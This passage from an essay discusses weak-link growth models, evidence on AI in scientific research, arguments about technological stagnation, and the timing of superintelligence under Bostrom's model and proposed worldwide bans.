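Both simulations assume that the population grows by 1 percent a year. To see what happens without this growth, Jones and Tonetti calculate the strength of the feedback between ideas and machines, which has to reach 1 for a constant population to sustain exponential growth. They get 0.95 if past trends continue and 2.06 if all machines improve like computers. At 0.95, a shrinking population would still face a ceiling, though a higher one.

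The data are too rough to show whether the true value is above or below 1. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in which years, a measurement they call "heroic". They find that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

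*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this emphasis on weak links. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts that automation will come sooner than Jones expects, and that growth will therefore reach at least 30 percent by 2040. The timing of automation matters a great deal for the next few decades but has little effect on whether progress eventually stops. That depends more on whether any essential task stays with people permanently.

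### AI in research so far

*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians did not settle it in three dimensions until 2025.

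Machines can therefore already do the hardest part of some research. But mathematics probably has fewer weak links than any other science, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. Within a day of the discovery, this proof was in a form a computer could check. People had also chosen the problem 35 years earlier.

Most scientists use AI for more ordinary work. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. If they worked forty hours and spent all the saved time on more research, they would get about a fifth more done. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing. The weak-link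 models predict this when machines speed up only some tasks. Saving time on part of a scientist's work also isn't evidence that AI could do all of it.

The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

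The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. That may be the most serious weakness for automated research, because a system that cannot recognise better work needs a person to check it, and that person's time limits how much research gets done. Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, though, and models are improving quickly. The results are good evidence that these models could not replace its researchers in November 2026, but they are little help in predicting what later models will be able to do.

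### Whether progress needs AI

The proof and the survey support the idea that AI could speed up science. To keep science going alone, AI would have to do nearly every essential task, including running experiments and choosing problems, and problems would have to get harder slowly enough for it to keep up. Even if AI could do all this, it would not follow that science done only by humans must stop.

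In a 2025 interview, the investor Peter Thiel argued that the West has had fifty years of technological stagnation. According to *EA as Antichrist*, an online summary of his views, he considers AI the only promising technology for avoiding further stagnation. This seems to be a judgement about the technologies now in sight, so it could be correct for the next few decades even if human researchers would find another way forward over the following thousand years.

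*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) replies that small advances and new combinations of old ideas often add up to large changes. But its examples include AI, so it does little to show that science would do as well without AI.

Two other arguments against the claim are stronger. If birth rates returned to replacement level, a constant number of human researchers could keep adding to knowledge without limit. People could also try to make themselves better at research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, have suggested genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to help manage the eventual transition to superintelligence.

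Davidson takes a position between these views. Davidson thinks slower population growth makes stagnation highly plausible, and that advanced AI makes explosive growth plausible too. This is a reason to expect AI to matter enormously, but it doesn't prove that progress requires AI.

AI might still be necessary in practice if β is near 3, because a constant number of human researchers would need tens of thousands of years to increase the stock of ideas tenfold, and a civilisation might not survive that long. The case that AI is necessary is much weaker if β is near 1.

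### Building AI later or never

Population decline is a much stronger argument against giving up AI researchers forever than against delaying them. If the number of researchers fell by 1 percent a year, 61 percent would remain after 50 years but less than 1 percent after 500 years. The world population is still growing, and the UN forecasts that more people will be alive at the end of a 50-year ban starting today than are alive now.

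The strongest case against a long delay is its effect on people who are already alive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by ending ageing. Under these assumptions, launching superintelligence now rather than never would raise their average life expectancy even at a 96 percent risk of killing everyone.

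Some delay is usually worthwhile when it makes an AI launch safer. Bostrom's basic formula gives an optimal wait of about nine years if the risk of disaster starts at 50 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, and about eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent. In either case, waiting longer would lose more people to ordinary deaths, which run at 170,000 a day, than it would save from an AI disaster. Very long waits make sense in the model mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

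These results depend on counting only existing people, and Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply defending the paper says its writer would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's support for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

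A delay of decades would do little harm to future generations. MacAskill's estimate of the risks other than an AI takeover implies a 0.05 to 0.5 percent chance that civilisation would end during a 50-year delay. A delay that made an AI catastrophe even one percentage point less likely would therefore improve the odds of survival. Bostrom similarly showed in 2003 that very long delays could be best for the long-run future if they lowered existential risk.

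A temporary ban could still become permanent. Bostrom warns that people might postpone the launch each time the date arrived. If healthy and fairly young people always made the decision, each new group might prefer to wait a few more decades. Competition between countries would probably end such a delay, but a strictly enforced worldwide treaty would remove that competition. An ageing population might shorten the delay, because older people have more to gain from an early launch.

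Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually. The length of the delay matters because restarting AI research would require enough researchers as well as permission. If the number of researchers fell by 1 percent a year, today's 12 million would become about 7 million after 50 years, which should be more than enough. After 500 years there would be about 80,000 across all fields, and they might be unable to maintain a modern chip industry, let alone rebuild one.
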